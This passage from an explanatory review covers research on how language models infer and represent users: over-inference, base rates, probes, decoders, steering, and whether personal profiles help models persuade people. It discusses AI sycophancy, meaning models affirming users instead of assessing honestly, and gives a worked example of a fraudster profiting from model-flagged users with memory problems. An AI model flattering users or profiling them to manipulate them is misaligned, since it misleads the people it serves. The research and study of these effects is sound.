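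A claim counted as over-inference even if it matched the user's full profile. This rule is right because the model's input did not establish that the guess was correct.

The rate also depends heavily on the task. It was 58% when models described the user's home and 27% when they chose a gift. Describing a stranger's home from a job and a hobby practically requires invention, and a different set of tasks would have given a different overall rate than 42%. Someone testing an assistant should use the requests its users actually make. A made-up detail does little harm in a playful description, but it could mislead later answers if the assistant saves it as a fact.

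Sun and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with two invented users and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's record grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. The model recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to retain earlier attributes, which partly explains the growth.

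When the researchers asked models to list their inferences about the user with the evidence for each, Claude judged less than 5% of the inferences incorrect. The same models over-inferred far more often while doing the tasks, so a tester needs to examine the claims in ordinary replies.

Asking models to check their own replies is also an unreliable way to compare them. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but Claude's figure for it was the highest. Kimi K2.5 reported the highest share, 58%, while Claude's figure for it was 43%. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two figures was −0.60, which would mean that models reporting less over-inference tend to do more of it.

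That result is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the correlation depends a good deal on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models that reported the least. Without them, it is −0.33, which could easily be chance with ten models. The data do show that models apply very different standards to themselves, so having the best self-audit is not a good reason to choose an assistant.

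A self-audit can still help a developer find a single model's worst replies to check by hand. For nine of the twelve models, a reply with more over-inference than the model's median had at least a 75% chance of getting a worse self-audit than a reply with less than the median.

### How often a guess about a rare trait is right

A model's inferences can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users have early memory problems, and a model tries to identify them from their messages. It flags 80% of the users who have memory problems (its *sensitivity*) and correctly does not flag 80% of the users who don't (its *specificity*).

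Among 1,000 users, 50 have memory problems and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

Calling this model "80% accurate" is true but misleading, since a model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. If the sensitivity stayed at 80%, the specificity would have to reach about 96% for half the flags to be right. The problem doesn't show up in a test sample with equal numbers of people with and without the trait, where 80% of the flags would be right. Results from balanced samples, such as the one Lee and colleagues used, therefore have to be recalculated for the population in which someone plans to use the model.

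A fraudster might profit from the inference even if only 17% of flagged users have memory problems. Suppose each phone call costs $1 and brings in an average of $10 from people with memory problems and nothing from anyone else. Calling all 1,000 users would cost $1,000 and bring in $500, a loss of $500. Calling only the 230 flagged users would cost $230 and bring in $400, a profit of $170.

The fraudster can also check the flags with a second test. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave 32 flagged people with memory problems and 38 without, so 46% of the remaining flags would be right. Such checks used to take hours of skilled work. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers using online sources that anyone can query. The agents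 matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. They used the web, not people's chats, but someone with a list of flagged users and their names could combine the two sources.

A wrong flag costs the fraudster a dollar, but it could harm the 190 people whom the model flags by mistake in other ways. Anna thought her dose had doubled because she was counting tablets, and a model might infer from this that she has memory problems. An assistant that acted on the flag might oversimplify its answers or suggest that a relative manage her medicines, and Anna might not get a proper answer about her tiredness. If the assistant asked her how she had worked out the dose, it could find the mistake without labelling her.

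## Reading the model's internal picture of the user

An assistant might act on a mistaken assumption about Anna's memory without mentioning it. A test that asks it to guess about her health shows only what it can infer when asked. Researchers look for unspoken assumptions mainly by asking the model directly, training a probe on its activations, or training a second language model to answer questions about those activations. Asking takes only a prompt, but the other two methods require access to the model's internals.

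### Asking the model what it assumes

When Anna asks whether it is normal to be this tired, she may want facts or reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models too often assume people want reassurance. Their paper, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, examines *social sycophancy*, which means affirming what people did or felt instead of giving an honest assessment. Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, has the model state what it assumes about the person who wrote a message.

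In the open-ended version, the model describes the three most likely "mental models" of the user and gives each a probability. One user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by unnecessary restrictions, 30% that they knew they might be in the wrong and wanted reassurance, and 20% that they resented social rules.

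The researchers tried this on nine models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama models and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The three smallest Qwen models couldn't keep to the required format, which left six. In the answers about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of them on average. For posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, all by people who were in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. For a sample of ordinary chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

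The scored version has the model rate nine assumptions from 0 to 1, which makes models and messages easier to compare. Five come from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek, such as emotional support or information. The researchers added four that they expected to matter for sycophancy: that the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, or knows more about the situation than the model.

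Cheng and colleagues checked both versions against human judgement on 90 messages. For the open-ended version, each model listed ten descriptions of the user, and people chose the best of the first, fifth and tenth. They picked the first description more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. For the scored version, three people rated the same nine assumptions. The largest models' scores had an average AUC of about 0.72. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a message that people rated high than to one they rated low, so guessing would give 0.5.

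The models' assumptions were therefore plausible, but they differed considerably from people's. Even a close match wouldn't show that a model uses its stated assumptions when it replies. A model might state that Anna seems worried, as an outside observer would, and then write the same reply it would have given anyone.

Asking a model about its assumptions can also change how it replies to the user. When the researchers had models score their assumptions before replying, the replies could become more sycophantic than usual. A tester who wants to know how an assistant normally treats Anna should ask about its assumptions in a separate copy of the conversation.

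### From assumptions to sycophancy

The scores correlated with the replies that followed. Replies contained more emotional validation when the model scored higher for assuming that the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and they accepted the user's premises more often when it scored higher for assuming that the user was right (0.47). But a distressing message could raise both the emotional support score and the warmth of the reply without either causing the other.

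To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the assumption scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then steered the models along the directions the probes found. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants validation" made replies more validating and more evasive. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept a doubtful premise.

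The rank correlations between steering strength and validation, calculated across nine strengths, were mostly above 0.89. Sycophancy therefore rose fairly consistently as the researchers strengthened the assumption, but rank correlations don't measure how much it rose.

Steering towards "the user wants objectivity" had the opposite effect to the one its label suggests, making replies hedge more. The researchers suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct. A probe's label describes its training data, so only an experiment can show what steering in that direction does.

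The probes also learned from other models' answers. One, for example, predicted Gemini's assumptions about the user from Llama's activations. Its success shows that Llama's activations contain enough information to work out a sensible reading of the message, but not that Llama had adopted that reading. The steering results are better evidence that something like these assumptions affects Llama's replies.

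Steering the assumptions reduced sycophancy about as much as steering sycophancy directly, but it lowered an automatic score of reply quality by about 10% at most, compared with as much as half for direct steering. This fits the idea that the assumption comes before the behaviour. The steering experiments didn't include GPT-4o or Gemini, because outsiders can't change their activations.

Steering did little to reduce *factual* sycophancy, such as agreeing with a wrong trivia answer, or to improve responses to questions that contained false beliefs about cancer. Even if steering removes a model's assumption that Anna wants reassurance, the model still needs correct information about whether her medicine causes tiredness.

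The researchers also scored eight real conversations, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during long exchanges with chatbots. As the conversations went on, scores for the assumption that the user wanted support and companionship rose for GPT-4o and Gemini but fell for Llama-70B. The rise isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone in such a conversation may want more companionship as it continues.

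Cheng and colleagues suggest that models assume people want reassurance because the models learned from conversations between people, and people want something different from an AI. The researchers tested the second claim with a survey. Some participants imagined asking an AI a question and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect. Others judged what the person asking the question was seeking from another human.

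| Questions | Expected reassurance or empathy from a person | Expected it from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts about who was in the wrong | 68% | 54% |
| Questions written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |

Participants who imagined an AI were more likely to expect objective information. But the wording differed between the groups, since one group said what they would *expect* and the other said what someone else was *seeking*. A follow-up avoided part of this problem by describing the same text as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Participants again thought the writer wanted more information and practical help when it was addressed to an AI.

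The survey supports the gap in expectations, but it doesn't show that training on human conversation produced the models' assumptions, or that users would prefer the objective answer once they got it. More than half of the participants expected comfort even from an AI, so an assistant that always assumed Anna wanted only facts would often be wrong too.

### Linear probes and a dashboard for users

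A probe reads information about the user from the model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to describe the user. In 2024, researchers at Harvard trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had too little data from real users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate the training conversations by playing users with known attributes.

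The group built the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which showed people how the model classified them and let them change the classification. Anna could have used a similar dashboard to see that the assistant had classified her as a less educated reader, and to correct that. According to Yida Chen's project page, one user said that someone of low socioeconomic status might be uncomfortable having to select "low" by hand.

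The following year, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, the group (Chen, Wu and colleagues) looked for the same attributes in several open models. They used *causal mediation analysis*, which splits the path from the user to the reply into two steps. First they measured how the user's attributes in the conversation affected the model's internal representation, as read by a probe. Then they edited the representation and measured how the reply changed.

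The study's poster reports results of the second step for 120 requests. Editing the representation had the same effects on the replies as stating the attribute in the prompt. As Chen and colleagues gradually increased the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested gradually more expensive items. The probes also worked to some extent on real people. Without further training, they predicted Reddit users' self-reported gender from their comments with 89.5% accuracy.

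The price experiment is good evidence that the edited direction affects what the model recommends, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents the *user's* wealth or expensive things in general. A tester could tell which by having the user ask for a gift for someone else whose budget is stated. If the edit raises the price of that gift too, the direction isn't specific to the user.

Probes can also give only the answers they were trained to give. The Harvard group included non-binary as a gender but later removed it, because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A probe with two options will label every user male or female, even when the user's messages contain no clue. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) reduces this problem by adding a "no information" option when training probes.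 It also reads the model's picture of the user at four points, from the introduction to six rounds of conversation later, which can show whether the picture fades or changes.

### What the words alone give away

Even a highly accurate probe may detect only the user's words, as the Rolls-Royce example suggested, and not a picture of the user that the model has formed.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how serious this problem is for the Harvard probes of 2024. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The classifier contained no language model, so it couldn't have formed any picture of the user.

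| Attribute | Best probe on Llama's activations | Word and letter counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The two are practically the same. The probes in the table read the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The Harvard group used a second set of probes for steering. These read the activations at the end of the user's message and scored below the word counts on all four attributes.

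Some of the clues the classifier used came from the models that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. A classifier can apparently learn how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays an old man, which is little evidence of how real old men write.

Garg calls the score from the words alone the *floor*, and expresses a probe's score as the share of the remaining distance that it covers:

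$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The *ceiling* is the best possible score given everything in the input. It is often unknown for language models, in which case Garg sets it to 1. A result from a different field shows what strong evidence looks like. Researchers trained probes to tell true from false statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The words in the number statements don't help classify the Spanish ones, so the floor was 0.49, but the probes scored 0.97, which gives $U$ = 0.48 / 0.51, or 0.94.

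For the user attributes, the floor is so high that a probe has little room to exceed it. Garg therefore concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. He didn't calculate a floor for the Reddit comments, where people weren't writing to display an attribute. The editing experiments don't depend on these accuracies and remain the better evidence from this line of work.

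The same problem appears when researchers apply probes trained on artificial conversations to real ones. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on requests that opened with a greeting and an explicit clue about the user. On similar requests, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70. So 98% accuracy on users who say who they are is a poor guide to what a probe will find in Anna's messages.

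### Information the model never uses

A probe can also accurately detect information that has no effect on the model's replies. A language model has to keep much of the conversation in its activations because any part might be needed later. Training a probe means searching thousands of activation values for any combination that predicts the attribute, and the search can find one that no later step in the model's computation uses.

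A probe can detect a trait of the user that the model doesn't use. Suppose Anna mentions that her grandchildren are visiting at the weekend, and a probe classifies her as over 60. The word "grandchildren" affected the model's activations, and the probe had learned to predict age from such effects. The model may use the same information only to keep track of who is visiting. Kamdar's experiment on users' beliefs may be another example, since his probe could read the beliefs but steering didn't reliably change the replies.

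An intervention can also fail because the direction that best *reads* an attribute isn't the best one for *changing* it. Holmov and colleagues found a large difference between the two in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered along the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user, 21% of the model's answers about the user changed. The 78% reported earlier came from their own method, which learns to read and write the model's picture of the user together. It compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression so that the copy gives the same answers about the user as the original did.

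Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use an attribute, but successful steering is much stronger evidence that it can use it, as long as a random change of the same size has less effect. That comparison matters because some models are easier to disturb. A random change flipped about twice as many answers in Qwen3-8B as in Llama.

### Revealed beliefs and the driving licence

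Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, take the labels for their probes from the model's own behaviour, because a probe trained on the truth about the user learns to correct the model's mistakes. If the assistant wrongly takes Anna for a student, the tester wants the probe to output "student".

Suppose a user mentions walking over the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. The tester copies the conversation and adds the question, "Where can I renew my driver's licence?" If the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. One answer could be a fluke, so the tester generates several and also asks other questions, such as where to travel nearby. Another language model reads each answer and picks the country where the answer implies the user lives, or "none of the above".

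In symbols, $x$ is the conversation, $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the follow-up questions, and $p_i(a)$ is the probability the judge gives to country $a$ after reading the answer to $z_i$. The revealed belief is the country with the highest average:

$$A_{\text{revealed}}(x) = \arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(a)$$

The tester also asks the same questions without the remark about Shibuya. Models often assume that a user is American when they have no information, so an answer about an American licensing office might reflect only this default.

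Now suppose that some tool reads the user's country from the activations $h$. Call its output $\hat{A}(h)$. *Consistency* is how often the tool agrees with the revealed belief:

$$\text{consistency} = P\big(\hat{A}(h) = A_{\text{revealed}}(x)\big)$$

A tool could pass this test by detecting that the conversation mentions Japan, even if this had no effect on the answer about the licence. The tester therefore edits the activations to $h'$, with the aim of making the tool output a new country $a'$, say France, and asks about the licence again. *Control* is how often the model's behaviour changes to match the target:

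$$\text{control} = P\big(A_{\text{revealed}}(x;\, h \to h') = a'\big)$$

*Decoder-control alignment* is how often the tool's reading of the edited activations matches what the model then does, whether or not the edit worked:

$$\text{alignment} = P\big(A_{\text{revealed}}(x;\, h \to h') = \hat{A}(h')\big)$$

An invented example shows how these measures differ. In 100 conversations with users whom the model places in Japan, the tool outputs "Japan" for 80, so consistency is 80%. The tester then edits all 100 towards France. The tool now outputs "France" for 98, but the model sends only 60 of the users to a French office, so control is 60%. In the two cases where the tool still outputs "Japan", the model still answers with Tokyo. The tool and the model therefore agree in 62 cases, so alignment is 62%. In the other 38, the edit made the tool output "France" but did not make the model send the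 user to a French office.

If the edited model sends the user to a French office, the representation can cause such an answer. To help show that it also caused the original answer, the tester can remove the signal for Japan without adding one for France and see whether the model returns to its default. To help show that the representation concerns the user, the tester can ask where the user's cousin in Canada should renew her licence. If the edited model sends the cousin to France as well, the edit has changed the subject of the conversation more than the picture of the user.

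### Decoders that answer questions

Training a separate probe for every attribute would be tedious, and nobody could list in advance everything a model might infer about Anna. Choi and colleagues instead used an approach called LatentQA. They trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives the activations and a question in ordinary English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

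The training data covered 80 categories of user attribute, such as marital status and exercise frequency, with 3 to 20 possible values each. It paired hidden instructions that revealed a value with questions whose answers should depend on that value. For example, the instruction might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder received the activations from the user's question but not from the instruction.

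They kept only the pairs in which the model's answer revealed the intended attribute. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was 78,964 of 399,232 pairs, or about 20%. Some of the discarded pairs were bad examples, but in many the model may not have used the information it had about the user. The results therefore describe cases where an assumption clearly affected the answer, and don't show how common such cases are.

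The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder identified participants' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the 8-billion-parameter model was asked directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' real gender did. A tool that reads the model's assumptions, including the wrong ones, should match the model's belief more often than the participant's real gender.

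Still, these scores are modest for an attribute with two common answers. The researchers also had difficulty getting a revealed belief from real conversations. When they had the model write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. They found only two requests that worked, one for an imaginary Wikipedia summary of the user's life and one for an obituary, and they kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender. They found no request that worked for attributes other than gender.

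Direct questions to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama identified gender 26% of the time when open-ended and 6% of the time when multiple choice. Guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so the larger model was probably avoiding the question. The decoder scored 47%. Choi and colleagues take these results as a sign that asking may become less reliable as models improve, which seems right. But the decoder did no better than guessing, so its score is little evidence that it read the larger model's assumption correctly.

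The control experiments showed that a decoder's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it can be used to change what the model assumes about the user. The researchers compared a decoder that read a single middle layer of the model with one that read all the layers, and found them about equally accurate. To change the user's attribute, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave the new answer. With the single-layer decoder, the adjustments changed the decoder's answer but left the model's behaviour largely as it was, because they had not changed the model's assumption about the user.

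### Is the decoder reading the model or the text?

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge and stereotypes. It might recover the gist of Anna's messages from the other model's activations, make its own inferences about her, and report those inferences as the other model's.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder given Llama's activations and ordinary Llama given the text both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral, accuracy was higher with the text (68%) than with the activations (61%). Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's on most tasks. When the decoder had learned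 facts that the model under study hadn't, it tended to answer with those facts.

The danger is greater for user attributes, because the decoder usually starts as a copy of the model under study. The two will tend to share stereotypes, so the decoder could match the model's revealed belief without reading it from the activations. Choi and colleagues partly address this by comparing the decoder with asking the same model directly, which gives that model the text. But the decoder had also been trained on tens of thousands of examples, so a fairer comparison would give the same training to a copy that reads the text instead of the activations.

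Choi and colleagues do have one result showing that their decoder responds to Llama's activations and not just to the text. They found groups of 8 to 26 neurons that led Llama to place a user in France, India or South Korea, then turned these neurons up while keeping the conversation the same. This could make Llama treat a user as French even though the user had said they couldn't start the day without kimchi stew. The decoder's answers followed the changes in Llama's behaviour fairly closely, although its training had included no such edits.

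*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the decoder's answers easier to check by placing an encoder with a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts between the activations and the decoder. The encoder passes on only the 16 most active concepts for each word or part of a word. It doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer. A person who doubts an answer can look up which concepts the decoder received.

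The system first learned to predict web text from these short lists, then learned to answer questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes. Huang and colleagues tested it on the other two, gender and age. With enough text in the first stage, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, although the restriction to short lists reduced performance on some harder tasks.

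The concept descriptions, which another automated system writes, vary in usefulness. In one example, a user asked about difficulty concentrating, and hidden instructions stated that she was a woman. The active concepts included one for words such as "girl" and "she". In another, the instructions implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A human checker can guess that both concepts relate to men, but learns little from the names about what the model assumed.

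### From open models to the largest assistants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Researchers can read and edit the internals of these models, but only the companies can do the same with the largest closed ones. Those closed models may differ, since direct questions about gender were already much less informative at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Commercial assistants may also reason in writing before they answer and draw on saved memories, so part of their picture of Anna may be in text that none of these experiments included.

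Some findings suggest that the results could carry over. Holmov and colleagues found that three models from different developers arranged their pictures of users in similar ways, though all three were small. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5, found representations of 171 emotions and showed that steering with them changed the model's behaviour.

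One of their checks addresses the Rolls-Royce problem. They gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion representations changed with the dose. The words stayed the same, so counting them could hardly explain the change, and the representations must reflect some understanding of what the number means for the person.

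The study also suggests that Claude doesn't represent the user's emotions in a special way. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. But the pattern was nearly the same when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generically named characters. When Claude writes to Anna, it may represent her worry much as it would represent a fictional character's.

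These representations mostly reflected the emotion relevant at that point in the text and didn't stay active throughout the conversation. The researchers also trained a probe to find a lasting record of a character's unexpressed emotion, and it scored well above chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most contained little emotion, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. Claude could still look back at Anna's earlier messages when they become relevant, as Kamdar's small model seemed to do with users' beliefs. In that case, a probe that reads only the latest point in the conversation could miss her worry, even though Claude would take it into account as soon as she mentioned the tablets again.

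## Measuring whether modelling a person helps a model influence them

If Anna decides to keep taking her medicine after talking to the assistant, the assistant may have worked out what was troubling her and addressed it, or it may have given a good general argument that would have reassured almost any tired patient.

A tester can separate these explanations by varying only the information the model has about each person. For example, the tester could randomly assign people to talk to a model that is given no profile, their own profile, or a stranger's profile labelled as theirs. Suppose these conversations move opinions by 10, 13 and 12 points respectively. The right profile adds 3 points, but a wrong one adds 2, perhaps because any profile makes the model write in a friendlier way, so only 1 point comes from having the right information about the person.

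People also reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so a model that isn't given a profile can still learn what they are like. A stricter test needs a target whose knowledge and values the tester controls.

### A target that only the right facts can persuade

Moore and colleagues built such a test, called MindGames. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

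Here is an invented game of this kind. The numbers show what each effect is worth to the target, and an asterisk marks an effect the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total at the start | Total after two chosen facts | Total after all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +2* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +2* | +2* | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | −2* | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

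At the start, the target counts unknown effects as zero and prefers C. If the persuader discloses that A speeds up development and that C harms safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader discloses everything, the target learns how good B is and chooses it. The persuader therefore has to disclose those two facts and withhold the other two. The facts to disclose depend on the target, since a target that disliked fast development would count A's speed against A.

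In the first experiment, the target was a program called the "rational bot", which always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see what the bot knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition.

Random disclosures would rarely work. Two of the nine facts help the persuader, two do harm and five make no difference. If the persuader makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

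$$\frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ possible sequences of disclosures, of which $7^n$ include neither harmful fact. Subtracting $6^n$ for each helpful fact removes the sequences that leave it out. The $5^n$ sequences that leave out both helpful facts are subtracted twice, so the formula adds them back once. The chance of winning peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 6% of the hidden games, while people won 29%. It disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game. Disclosing five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance. People disclosed only 2.5 facts per game and asked more questions, 6.1 compared with o3's 4.7. In the revealed games, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Once o3 had the information about the bot's mind, it was much better than people at working out which facts would change the bot's choice.

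Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, which is weaker than concluding that it had none. They point out that o3 could have failed because it had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of who knows what. The bot's unhelpful manner, which is unlike most conversation, could also have caused the failure. GPT-4o classified the persuaders' messages for the bot and may have made some mistakes.

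They tested the April 2025 version of o3, whose predecessor o1-preview had also done worse than people. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the 6% is a poor guide to current assistants. The researchers have published their code, so testers can run the hidden and revealed games with a newer model.

### The same game with people as targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those values best. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey before the game. The table shows the share of games each kind of persuader won.

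| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

When people replaced the rational bot as the target, o3's share of wins in hidden games rose from 6% to 51%. Its lead over human persuaders there could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but 51% is far above the random baseline. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, so it didn't win by finding out what its targets thought. The researchers calculated that o3 would have won just 2% of those games if the rational bot had received the same disclosures.

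Part of the explanation is that people are more cooperative than the bot. They volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good they may have accepted the one the persuader wanted, whereas the bot kept its original choice. Mistakes alone don't explain the difference, because people with assigned values almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. People could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 tried to change a value rather than supply a missing fact, arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

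The comparison most relevant to user modelling is between o3's own hidden and revealed games. Seeing the target's mental states raised o3's success by 59 points against the bot, 15 points against people with assigned values and 51 points against people with their own values. The 15-point gain could be due to chance. The 51-point gain is statistically significant under the exclusion rules the researchers had planned, but not when they relaxed those rules.

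The researchers excluded more than half of the games in both the second and third experiments. In the second, they dropped 47 of 413 games as unfinished and another 182 because the target's initial choice didn't fit the assigned values. In the third, they dropped 52 of 422 games as unfinished and another 224 because the target's initial choice didn't match their survey answers. Dropping the mismatches makes sense, since a target who has misread the proposals isn't playing the intended game. But it left only 18 games in which o3 could see a real person's values, and o3 won 17 of them.

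MindGames is therefore good evidence that a model can persuade people without working out what they think. It also provides weaker evidence, still worth taking seriously, that a model might persuade them much more often if it already knew what they thought. An assistant with a year of saved memories about Anna starts closer to the revealed condition than to the hidden one.

### Giving a model personal information

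Experiments on real opinions have tested this by giving only some persuaders personal information. Early results favoured personalization. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had matched to a psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. These studies tested single messages, not conversations.

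In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

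Participants who faced GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who faced humans without them. Because this comparison changes both the opponent and the information, the test of user modelling is the comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, with a 95% interval from 3% lower to 128% higher.

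The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, the researchers corrected a calculation error, which changed the *p*-value from 0.04 to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now say the comparison can't establish whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The same information didn't detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

A much larger project found a small effect. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of personalising. The first put the participant's initial opinion and stated reasons for it into the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same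 information in a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much each of several possible replies will change the person's opinion, so that the system can send the one with the largest predicted effect.

Together, these methods added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Several other changes the researchers tested had larger effects:

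| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies for open models | 2.3 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was probably about the same size as the earlier version, so the researchers attribute its advantage to post-training. They also counted the factual claims in each conversation and found that conditions with more claims were usually more persuasive. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

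### Why the results may differ

The two debate experiments may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, and their interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. If the benefit really was larger in their study, reply length could explain it. Their instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its points carefully, while the models in the larger project could add another argument.

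The models could also learn more from the conversations in the larger project. Participants there were discussing their own opinions, so a model without a profile could respond to whatever they said. In the debates, participants defended a side the researchers had picked for them. Their messages were therefore a poor guide to what they believed, so a profile would be more useful.

Personal information also can't help much if people respond similarly to the same arguments. Suppose half of all patients respond best to evidence that side effects fade, and half to evidence about the risks of stopping. If the better argument moves a patient by 12 points and the other by 10, using one argument for everyone gives an average of 11, and perfect knowledge of each patient would add 1 point. If the other argument moved people by only 2 points, perfect knowledge would add 5. So personal information may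 have a small effect because people respond alike, not because the model understood them poorly.

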